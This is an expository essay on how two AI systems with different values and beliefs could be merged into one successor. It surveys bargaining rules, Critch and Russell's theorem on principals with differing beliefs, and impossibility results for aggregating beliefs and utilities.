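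| Rule | A's share | A's weight relative to B's | A's share if B's utilities are doubled | A's share if A has 0.3 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.866 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.618 | 0.733 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.828 | 0.775 |
| Relative utilitarianism, menu-contingent | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
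| Relative utilitarianism, setting-contingent | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

### How power enters

If A has a payoff of 0.3 to fall back on, it gains only x − 0.3 from a deal. Nash's rule now maximises (x − 0.3)√(1 − x), which raises A's share of the resource from 0.667 to 0.767 and its weight from 0.866 to 1.035 times B's. The fallback causes this change even though A never uses it and neither AI's values have changed.

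The bargaining rule itself can also favor the more powerful party. Without Nash's symmetry condition, his other three conditions allow a rule that applies an exponent to each party's gain before multiplying the gains together. Kıbrıs describes these exponents as the parties' bargaining power. With exponents of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and no fallback for either, A gets 0.75.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies Nash's rule to two movements racing to control the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side's utility runs from 0 for defeat to 100 for total victory. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Both sides can do better by compromising, because each can give up what it cares about least. On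 the curve of compromises that Tomasik assumes, Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The implied weights are only about 3 to 2, so setting them equal to the ecologists' 4-to-1 odds of winning would give a different compromise.

A party can also have leverage that its odds of winning do not reflect. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, so staples would get a third of the resources. Suppose someone then designs a staple that can hold paperclips. The staple maximiser can offer to use this design in return for a larger share. If each unit of resources spent on staples also yields half a unit's worth of paperclips, Nash's rule raises the staple share from a third to a half. The paperclip maximiser still gains, as paperclip output rises from 0.667 to 0.75.

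Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". He acknowledges the moral objection that fairness and democracy seem to require an equal say for everyone, but he sees no way to avoid the weighting. People who value equality can make it one of their own goals, which will then count in proportion to their power. His conclusion is plausible as a forecast, since a strong party can refuse any deal that is worse for it than fighting, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. A's fallback of 0.3 might come from honest work or from theft, and Nash's rule gives the same result in both cases. People whom neither system represents have no disagreement point, so they count only if one of the parent systems cares about them.

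Ignoring power can produce a deal that the stronger side would reject. *Gains from trade*, a 2013 LessWrong post, imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that may own one leaf. If each side's utility runs from 0 to 1 over everything that could happen, and the two are added, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug, which the republic would never agree to. The post instead sets 0 at a party's payoff without a deal and 1 at what it would get if it controlled all of the other's decisions. The republic stands to gain only a leaf, so this scale magnifies its utilities enormously, and its goals dominate the sum.

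Commenters on the post found cases where this goes wrong. If two parties value resources evenly and one owns slightly more, the richer one takes everything. A party might then refuse a gift that benefits both of them, because it would leave the other slightly richer. The post argued that a party who knows nothing about its future partners should expect to gain more from the deals that go its way than it loses from the others. The critics replied that most parties roughly know whether they are strong or weak. Peitler and Schlag's menu-contingent bargaining rule avoids the worst of this. It also measures gains from the disagreement point, but it excludes any deal that leaves a party below that point.

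All of these rules take the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make no deal, as given. That is reasonable in the case Nash studied, where neither party can affect the other without its consent. But two AIs that might fight can change what the other gets without a deal, so each has a reason to make threats.

### Bargaining once or every time

Parents can use a bargaining rule to choose weights and build a successor that keeps them, or they can build a successor that applies the rule again in each new situation. These successors are different systems, because no single expected-utility preference can reproduce the choices of Nash's rule. Peitler and Schlag prove the same of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. When the only basic plans are "A wins" and "B wins", both rules rank a coin toss strictly above either plan, which the independence axiom forbids, as in Diamond's example.

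Fixed weights and renewed bargaining give different results once circumstances change. Suppose A and B adopt the Nash weights from the resource example, 0.866 to 1, and their successor then finds a second unit of the resource. With the weights fixed, it still spends a third of a unit on B's goal and the remaining 1.667 units on A's. Anything more it finds also goes to A's goal. If the supply instead shrinks to 0.3 units, B's goal gets all of it. A successor that reapplied Nash's bargaining rule after each change would always give two thirds of the supply to A's goal and one third to B's.

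Fixed weights look bad for B here only because the parents did not plan for the change. Suppose they know from the start that there will be either one unit or three, with equal probability. If they bargain again when they find out which, A's expected utility is 1.333 and B's is 0.789. If they instead apply Nash's rule once to the whole plan, they reserve two thirds of a unit for B in both cases. A's expected utility is still 1.333, but B's rises to 0.816 because B dislikes risk and the amount it gets no longer varies.

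Alexander's two regions, each suited to a different product, show a larger loss. If a system finds the regions one at a time and applies Nash's rule to each, it splits both in half and makes 7.5 of each product, which is no better than the treaty the merger was supposed to improve on. A system with fixed equal weights makes 10 of each. Nash's rule ignores the units in which each AI's utility is measured, so applying it to each region separately doesn't account for the first region mattering twice as much to the paperclip AI as the second.

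Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must maximise a weighted sum with fixed weights if it has to give the same expected result whether the parties settle before or after they learn which situation they face. If settling early only has to be no worse for anyone, and the rule also meets Nash's contraction condition, then the only possible rules are weighted sums of this kind and the egalitarian rule. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* derives the same two kinds of rule from an axiom about negotiating in stages. Both kinds of rule need a common unit that stays the same from one situation to the next.

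Peitler and Schlag recommend menu-contingent scales for bargaining, where fairness concerns what the parties can achieve together, and setting-contingent scales for a policymaker who makes a series of decisions and needs to stay consistent. A merged system fits both descriptions, since it begins as a bargain and then makes decisions for as long as it runs. After the handover, neither parent is left to walk away from a deal, so a system that bargained afresh would have to work out what each parent would have got without one, in situations that arose after both were gone. Its builders would have to specify in advance how it should do that, and their choice would affect the shares just as A's fallback of 0.3 did.

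## What happens when the two disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both parents and the merged system use the same probabilities. Two AIs trained by different companies may use different ones, as may two governments that order a shared system. Critch and Russell showed that in that case the weights in the sum, instead of staying fixed, shift toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. That party then gets more of what it wants, even in matters unrelated to its predictions.

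### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's setting, two principals obtain one system to act for both. Before it starts, they agree on a policy, a rule for choosing the system's action after every possible sequence of observations and earlier actions. The system remembers everything and can randomise. Each principal has its own utility function and its own probabilities for what the system will observe and what its actions will lead to. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal now depends on how each principal rates it by its own beliefs.

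In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

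A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 whatever r is. The proof goes through the possible values of r:

- **Below 1/3:** Bob gets the whole cake, whatever its colour, and Alice expects 0.
- **Exactly 1/3:** splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, for instance by splitting a red cake and giving Bob a green one, but then Alice expects only 18. The most she can expect is 20, if the robot always splits.
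- **Between 1/3 and 2/3:** the robot always splits, and each expects 20.
- **2/3 or more:** the first two cases repeat with Alice and Bob swapped.

No value of r gives both of them 27, and every value leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would.

Alice and Bob would not bet on a mild disagreement. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would rather have half the cake for certain.

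### The theorem

Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights w1 and w2, each action it prescribes maximises

w1 · P1 · E1(U1) + w2 · P2 · E2(U2).

Here P1 is the probability that the first party assigned, before the system started, to everything the system has since observed, given the system's actions. E1(U1) is the first party's expected utility from the action under consideration, calculated with that party's beliefs after updating on those observations. P2 and E2(U2) are the corresponding quantities for the second party. If the parties share all their beliefs, P1 always equals P2, so the common factor doesn't affect the choice and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

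With equal starting weights, the formula produces the cake bet. When the robot sees a red cake, the formula multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

Both parts of the formula apply to the asteroid that the paperclip AI thinks is 80% likely to contain iron and the staple AI thinks is 30% likely to. Suppose their successor starts with equal weights and runs the test that is right nine times in ten. The paperclip AI gave a positive result a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the staple AI gave it 0.34. If the result is positive, the paperclip AI's weight becomes about 2.2 times the staple AI's. From then on, the successor also has to put the chance of iron at 97% when it works out a plan's effect on paperclips and at 79% when it works out the effect on staples.

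The proof starts from the line argument behind Harsanyi's theorem, which still works when each party computes its expected utility with its own beliefs. So a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w1 · E1(U1) + w2 · E2(U2), with both expectations taken at the start.

The second step is to imagine a hidden coin that lands heads with probability w1 and tails with probability w2. If it lands heads, the world works as the first party believes and only the first party's utility counts. If it lands tails, the same holds for the second party. A policy's average score in this game equals the weighted sum above, so the game's best policy is also Pareto-optimal for the two parties. The player treats each observation as evidence about how the coin landed. In the cake example, a red cake raises the probability of heads from 50% to 90%. These changing probabilities are the changing weights in the theorem.

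The parties therefore choose one plan at the start, using fixed weights, and don't revise their deal along the way. The changing weights describe how that plan unfolds.

The imaginary coin determines both how the world works and whose goal is right to pursue. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) calls this link between "is" and "ought" a fiction and notes that many people would consider mixing the two a mistake. He also suggests that a mind built this way might feel as though it were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

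### How far the weights move

Suppose Alice gives some event a 70% chance of happening on each trial and Bob gives it 30%. Whenever it happens, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is multiplied by 7/3, and whenever it doesn't, the ratio is divided by 7/3. If they start with equal weights and the event happens in four of the first five trials, the ratio is

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 12.7.

Alice now has about 93% of the total weight. If the event keeps happening four times in five, her weight after 20 trials will be about 26,000 times the other's.

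Alice ends up with more weight than Bob if her estimate is closer to the truth than his, even if it is wrong. If she estimates 70%, he estimates 30%, and the event happens in 55 of 100 trials, her estimate is poor but closer, and her weight ends up about 4,800 times his.

Economists had found the same mathematics in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives or eventually ends up with nothing depends only on beliefs and on how heavily each consumer discounts the future. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through a simple version in which two equally patient people divide a fixed supply each period. In one simulation, both people have wrong beliefs, but the first person's are closer to the truth. That person starts with half the supply and has an average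 of 92% after 100 periods, across 10,000 runs. If the two were equally far from the truth, their shares would swing back and forth forever.

In QuantEcon's model, each person's share of the supply equals their share of the weight, because each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. With other utility functions, the shares can change much more abruptly. If Alice and Bob each valued every tonne of steel equally, a system with equal starting weights would put all its steel into Alice's goal after the event happened once, because the ratio of her weight to Bob's would then be 7 to 3. If the event then failed to happen the next two times, all the steel would go to Bob's goal.

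So two parties can agree on the starting weights and still not know which goal their system will pursue a year later. To predict that, an outsider would need to know both parties' priors and what the system will observe.

### A test in a small simulated world

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system that follows the theorem. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which a simulated agent crosses a grid of icy squares. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the agent had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square on each move.

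In the first run the ice was not slippery, so the first principal was right. The agent initially headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row. The first principal had been certain this would happen, and the second had given it about a 17% chance. The first principal's weight had therefore grown about sixfold relative to the second's, so the agent turned round and went to goal 1.

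A party that is certain of something false can lose all its influence in one step. This happened in the second run, where the ice was slippery and the agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, and the agent went to goal 2.

Because a losing party may want to abandon the deal, Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing principal would have expected to do at each point of the journey. They ran 100 simulations from each point under that principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal expected to do well until the agent changed direction, and then the forecast dropped sharply. In the second run, the first principal lost all hope of doing well at the first slip.

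The experiment confirmed that the mathematics works as expected in a world with two goals and one disputed fact. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that individual researchers had taken an interest but that there had not been much follow-up work.

### Why both sides sign, and one regrets it

Each party expects its own influence to grow. Before the first of the 70-30 trials, Alice sees a 70% chance that her share of the weight will rise to 70% and a 30% chance that it will fall to 30%, so her expected share is 58%. Bob expects the same for his own share, based on his beliefs. Over 20 trials, Alice predicts that the event will happen 14 times, which would put her ahead by almost 900 to 1, while Bob predicts six times, which would put him ahead by the same margin. Either result would leave one of them with almost no influence.

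Critch told Filan that he does not regard the theorem as advice on how such a system should work. He studied Pareto-optimal policies because they make agreement more likely. A plan that wastes a chance to please one side may leave that side worse off than it would be with no deal, and so drive it away. If the sides are two countries, the result might be an arms race. But whoever came in with mistaken beliefs loses out from the same bets that make the deal attractive. Of the harms his work might do, he most feared that someone would run the formula as it stands, and that people would sign up to a system that looked excellent to all of them and turned out very badly for some.

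*Complete Class*, a 2018 LessWrong post, compares the result with futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposed form of government, in which citizens vote on values and bet money on which policies will serve them. Citizens who lose bets under futarchy keep their votes, but the post points out that the parties in Critch's theorem stake theirs. The post suggests that the outcome might be less harsh than it looks, because sensible parties would not bet everything and the winners would want to look after the losers.

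The first of these reassurances holds only if the parties' utility functions make losing everything bad enough. If having no cake had a utility of −100 for Alice and Bob instead of 0, the bet would be worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17 to each, and they would split the cake. But if each were 99% sure of the colour, the bet would be worth 28.7 and they would take it, so even a strong dislike of losing doesn't protect a party that is almost sure it will win. The second reassurance holds only if the winner's goal includes some concern for the loser, which a pure paperclip maximiser would not have.

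A deeper objection is that the bet may not be a real improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar each. Both sides want each trade, and the two trades have the same mathematical form. But the bet depends on a disagreement about probability in which Ann and Bill can't both be right, whereas the fruit swap depends only on tastes, which can't be mistaken.

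They propose a stricter test, in which a change counts as an improvement only if both parties want it and both would still want it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test when the alternative is an even split. Alice prefers the bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no single belief would satisfy both.

The test allows some deals between people who disagree. In another of their examples, an inventor who is 90% sure that her company will succeed sells half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30%. She wants to avoid the risk and he is willing to bear it, so both would want the deal whether they put the chance at 90% or 30%. A merger that saves two AIs from a war could pass for the same reason. Gilboa and colleagues would object only to extra terms that both sides like purely because at least one of them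 is mistaken.

### Would the disagreement survive the negotiation?

Bob might become less sure that the cake is green when he learns how sure Alice is that it is red. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

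Suppose two AIs initially think an asteroid has a 50% chance of containing iron, and each privately runs a test that is right nine times in ten. One gets a positive result and moves to 90%. The other gets a negative result and moves to 10%. If each knows how the other's test works, it can infer the other's result from the other's new estimate. Both then combine the two results and return to 50%. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

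Betting reveals information in the same way. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) showed that if two people share a prior and each knows what kind of information the other could have, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. Two such AIs would discuss the cake bet and reject it before they built the robot.

Critch and Russell therefore need a disagreement that persists after discussion. They assume that each principal's beliefs are common knowledge when the system is built, and that neither principal wants to revise its beliefs further. Aumann's theorem implies that ideally rational parties can still disagree under these assumptions only if their priors differ. The paperclip AI's 80% and the staple AI's 30% are a disagreement of this kind.

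In the interview with Filan, Critch argued that Aumann's assumptions are far from true of people. Whatever counts as a person's prior comes from genes, upbringing and culture, which differ. He also doubted that people who disagree ever have full common knowledge of the disagreement, because they can't be certain they mean the same things by their words. In his experience, long enough conversation always turns up some confusion or some difference in information. This doubt about common knowledge also counts against his own theorem, which assumes it as Aumann's does. If two principals have misunderstood each other, their system will still shift the weights, and one of them will lose influence because of a confusion that more conversation could have cleared up.

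When one side knows more, Critch suggests that the parties could trade information for influence before they fix the policy. If Bob has seen the bakery's order book and Alice hasn't, she might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for a look at it. That could leave her better off than losing the whole cake on a bet she would not have made if she had known what Bob knew. Critch leaves open how to arrange such a trade and how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs.

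## Can the merged system hold one compromise belief and one compromise goal?

A system that follows Critch and Russell's formula evaluates each parent's goal using that parent's probabilities, so it has no single probability that the asteroid contains iron. A more ordinary design would have one, somewhere between the parents' 80% and 30%, and would maximise the expected value of a single utility function that blends theirs. But the decision theorist Howard Raiffa noted in 1968 that a system averaging its parties' beliefs and utilities can reject a plan that all of them prefer.

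### The safe

Dai gave an example in the same 2008 post as the 60% threshold. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and the next day they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90% sure of a different combination. An AI that tries its own combination expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than the 2 it would get by using the dollar elsewhere.

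Suppose they merge first and give their successor the average of their priors. The successor assigns each guess a 45% chance of being right. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the 2 it can get for the dollar elsewhere, so it leaves the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. The cake bet leads to the same conflict. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the even split, but a system with equal weights and averaged beliefs scores the bet at 30 and the split at 40.

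### The impossibility theorems

Blending the beliefs in ways other than averaging also fails. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They proved that if the group also accepts any belief its members all share and always makes Pareto-optimal decisions, it must take its beliefs entirely from one member.

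*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) examines whether any expected-utility maximiser can satisfy the Pareto principle for one fixed set of parties, without requiring a rule that works for every possible group. If the principle only requires the merged system to prefer what every party strictly prefers, the system must copy one party's beliefs and utility function and ignore everyone else's. If the principle also requires it to side with a party whose preference nobody opposes, no expected-utility maximiser can satisfy it.

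Both results require the parties to be diverse. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* explains that for two parties, this only means that their beliefs differ and that their utility functions are neither the same nor exact opposites, ignoring units and zero points. With three or more parties, the condition is stricter. Each party must care about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent, and no party's probabilities may be a weighted combination of the others'. When the parties are not diverse in this sense, a real compromise is sometimes possible.

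The argument for two parties is short. Suppose the successor has a tonne of steel, which it can turn into paperclips, turn into staples or leave idle. Compare two plans:

- Make paperclips if the asteroid contains iron, and otherwise leave the steel idle.
- Spin a wheel that has an 80% chance of landing on "paperclips", and otherwise leave the steel idle.

The paperclip AI is indifferent between them, because it puts the chance of iron at 80%. The staple AI is also indifferent, because neither plan makes any staples. By the Pareto principle, the successor must be indifferent too. If it values paperclips at all, it must put the chance of iron at 80%. The same comparison with staples and a 30% wheel shows that if it values staples at all, it must put the chance of iron at 30%. It can't hold both probabilities, so one of the two products is worth nothing to it.

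Mongin proves the general case with algebra. As in Critch and Russell's proof, he starts from a weighted sum of the parents' expected utilities, each by that parent's own beliefs, which must equal the successor's expected utility. Take any event, and let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the parents give it and p the successor's. If all utilities are measured from the same baseline outcome, then every outcome must satisfy

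w1 · (p − p1) · U1 + w2 · (p − p2) · U2 = 0.

Because the parents' values are diverse, U1 can change while U2 stays the same, and vice versa, so each term must be zero by itself. If p1 and p2 differ, p can equal only one of them, so the other parent's weight must be zero.

The full Pareto principle rules out even this one-sided solution. The staple AI prefers staples to idle steel and the paperclip AI is indifferent, so the successor must value staples. By the same reasoning, it must also value paperclips.

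The argument so far assumes that the successor values a tonne of paperclips equally whether or not the asteroid contains iron. Mongin showed that without this assumption the conflict disappears, because the successor can add up the parents' expected utilities. But then nobody can tell from its choices what it believes. With equal weights, it acts like a system that puts iron at 50% and values a tonne of paperclips at 1.6 with iron and 0.4 without, and a tonne of staples at 0.6 with iron and 1.4 without. It also acts like a system that puts iron at 10% and has different values. Critch and Russell's system is of this kind. When Mongin added a method for determining the probabilities, the impossibility returned, but only in circumstances where the parents' values are diverse enough.

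### Does every agreement deserve respect?

The successor that leaves the safe shut may be making the right decision. Suppose that whichever AI opens the safe keeps the contents, which are worth $1.50 to either of them. Together they would spend $2 on a safe that only one of them can open. Both want to go ahead only because each is almost sure that the other is wrong.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", meaning that the parties have the same preference but opposite reasons for it. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to change very little. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives an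 outside funder no reason to build it, since the two groups' reasons contradict each other. The agreement doesn't give the funder a reason to refuse, either.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two men each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. One who is 85% sure of winning has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting, so he prefers to fight. If both are that confident, they agree to the duel, and the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. If they had the same beliefs, at least one of them would want to back out.

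Mongin shows that if two parties have different probabilities and rank some two outcomes in opposite orders, they agree on infinitely many pairs of plans for opposite reasons. For example, the paperclip AI and the staple AI would both choose "paperclips if there is iron, staples if there isn't" over the reverse.

The case for overruling such agreements is that beliefs can be mistaken and tastes can't, which is also the reasoning behind the fruit swap and the oil bet. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin relies on the same contrast but admits that beliefs and tastes are hard to separate. A large fortune is worth less to someone who knows he will die tomorrow, so even the value placed on an outcome depends partly on beliefs. The staple AI might value steel mills only because it expects them to lead to staples, and a merger that treated this as a taste would protect a belief that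 could be mistaken.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to plans whose outcomes depend on events to which all parties give the same probability, such as spins of a fair wheel. "Make paperclips if the asteroid contains iron" is not such a plan, so the two-party argument no longer applies. They prove that a merged system satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of the parties' probabilities and its utility function is a weighted combination of their utility functions. Ruling out negative weights requires stronger conditions.

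The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities, so the paperclip AI could supply most of the beliefs and the staple AI most of the goal. With equal weights on beliefs, the successor gives iron a 55% probability. In the duel, it gives each man an even chance of winning, so the duel is worth −2 to each of them and the successor calls it off.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives a reason to worry less that limiting the principle so severely throws away good agreements along with bad ones. It builds on a test by the economists Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, in which each party reconsiders a plan using the other parties' beliefs as well as its own. A system that averages beliefs and utilities respects every agreement that passes this test, which includes the deal between the inventor and the investor but not the duel.

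A harder objection is that agreement on a probability can be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the limited principle can force a merged system to follow its parties' agreement even when they would all have changed their minds after pooling their private information. In an example from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10%, their average is also 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. Two AIs can avoid this mistake by telling each other what they have observed before they merge.

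A merger also requires both parties' consent. Mongin, like Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, is advising an observer who can overrule the parties, but nobody can overrule two AIs that are free not to merge. Each of Dai's AIs expects to lose 0.7 units if the successor leaves the safe shut, so it will join only if it expects the merger to bring it at least that much in other ways. Even if the argument against spurious unanimity is right about what a merged system should do, it may therefore be a poor way to predict what two confident AIs will build.

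### Leaving some options unranked

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, studied agents that cannot always rank two plans, as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can. Such an agent has a range of probabilities it finds plausible, and it prefers one plan to another only if the first is better under all of them. If each plan is better under some of them, the agent leaves the two unranked.

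In their example, two governments are judging a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. To respect every preference the two governments share, the European Commission must use only the probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%. The Commission therefore ends up with a narrower range than either government. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments.

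This solution does not work if each parent has one exact probability. Danan and colleagues proved that the Pareto principle then requires the merged system to hold a single belief too, which brings back the original conflict. For such cases, they limit the principle to plans whose possible outcomes all parties value in the same way. The merged system may then use any blend of the parties' probabilities, so the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%. An earlier proposal by the economist Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues uses every such blend, in case biases have distorted people's beliefs. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes, the resulting ranking is incomplete, because one policy counts as better than another only if it is better under every blend.

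A system that has to act needs a way to choose even when its range of beliefs doesn't rank its options. Suppose the successor uses the whole range from 30% to 80% as its probability that an asteroid contains iron, and a mission there is worth 10 to it if there is iron and −10 if there isn't. The mission's expected utility is 6 at one end of the range and −4 at the other, so the successor can't rank it against staying at home, which is worth 0. Danan and colleagues show that nearly any consistent way of settling such cases amounts to scoring each plan by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities. If the successor gives the worst case a weight of a, the mission scores 6 − 10a, and the successor launches it whenever a is below 0.6. The parents would have to agree on the value of a, or on a rule for choosing it, before the merger.

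The approach also depends on treating each probability as either plausible or not. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility come in degrees. Each probability has a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for the rest. An agent judges one plan at least as good as another unless the first is worse under some probability by more than that probability's penalty. Implausible probabilities can still block a preference, but only when the stakes are high.

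The impossibility returns with this more realistic picture. Nakamura proved that the merged system must ignore some party unless there is a probability that every party finds most plausible. If one AI's best guess is 50% and the other's is 51%, the merged system must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's guess almost as good as its own. Two AIs trained by different companies would rarely agree exactly on every question, so this condition would almost never hold in practice. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would help here, as it does for Danan and colleagues.

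Kurata and Nakamura found another difficulty, which concerns how a merged system should handle its parties withholding judgement. They consider a principle that seems to go naturally with Pareto's. If no party judges X to be at least as good as Y, the merged system shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the probability of the first state is somewhere between 20% and 80%.

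At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she won't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Bob won't either, because he expects 10 if the chance is 20%. By the new principle, the merged system can't make that judgment. Yet the two utilities add up to −40 in both states, so a system with equal weights prefers the status quo whatever the probability. Kurata and Nakamura proved that no choice of weights solves the problem in general. Unless the parties share one exact probability, the merged system has to ignore somebody's values, even if the parties have identical ranges. Kurata and Nakamura trace this to spurious unanimity again, since Ann and Bob rely on opposite ends of the same range.

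The difficulty goes away if the principle applies only where the parties value the outcomes alike. For every pair of plausible probabilities, one from each party, the merged system's range must then include some weighted average of the two. If Ann's range were 60% to 80% and Bob's 20% to 30%, any single probability from 30% to 60% would meet this requirement. If their ranges shared more than one probability, the merged system would also need a range rather than a single probability.

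Parties that are unsure of their values are easier to combine. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each party a set of utility functions and assume that all parties agree on the probabilities. The same principle then does not require excluding any party, provided all the functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way. The merged system needs a weighted sum for each combination of one utility function from each party.

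The table shows what each design gives up, and what it would do with Dai's safe if the successor had both AIs' dollars.

| Design of the merged system | What it gives up | What it does with the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one party's belief and goal | The other party's values | Tries one guess |
| Judges each party's goal by that party's own belief | A single belief | Tries both guesses |
| Averages beliefs and utilities separately | Agreements that rest on opposite beliefs | Tries neither guess |
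| Uses only beliefs that all parties find plausible | A complete ranking, and a party's values if no belief is shared | Must copy one party, as the AIs share no belief |
| Uses every blend of the parties' beliefs | A complete ranking, and agreements that rest on opposite beliefs | Can't rank trying one guess against trying none |

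## How can two bodies of belief be merged, and what goes wrong?

A merged system with one compromise belief and one compromise goal can't respect every preference that its parents share. Two AIs, or two governments that commission a system together, might still choose that design because it is simple. They would then need a rule for combining two sets of beliefs. Statisticians have developed such rules for probabilities, and computer scientists have for statements that a system either accepts or doesn't. Under either kind of rule, the merged system can believe something that neither parent believed.

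### Two ways to average probabilities

Suppose one AI gives an event a probability of 99%, the other gives it 50%, and their opinions count equally. The linear pool is the ordinary average, 74.5%. The logarithmic pool uses the geometric average, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This is √(0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.704, for the event happening and √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.071, for it not happening. These don't add up to one, so the pool divides each by their total, which gives the event a probability of about 91%.

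Confidence counts for more in the logarithmic pool. If the first AI moves from 99% to 99.99%, the linear pool rises only to 75%, but the logarithmic pool rises to 99%. If either AI gives an outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the other AI thinks, because it multiplies their probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines the logarithmic pool only for parties that rule nothing out.

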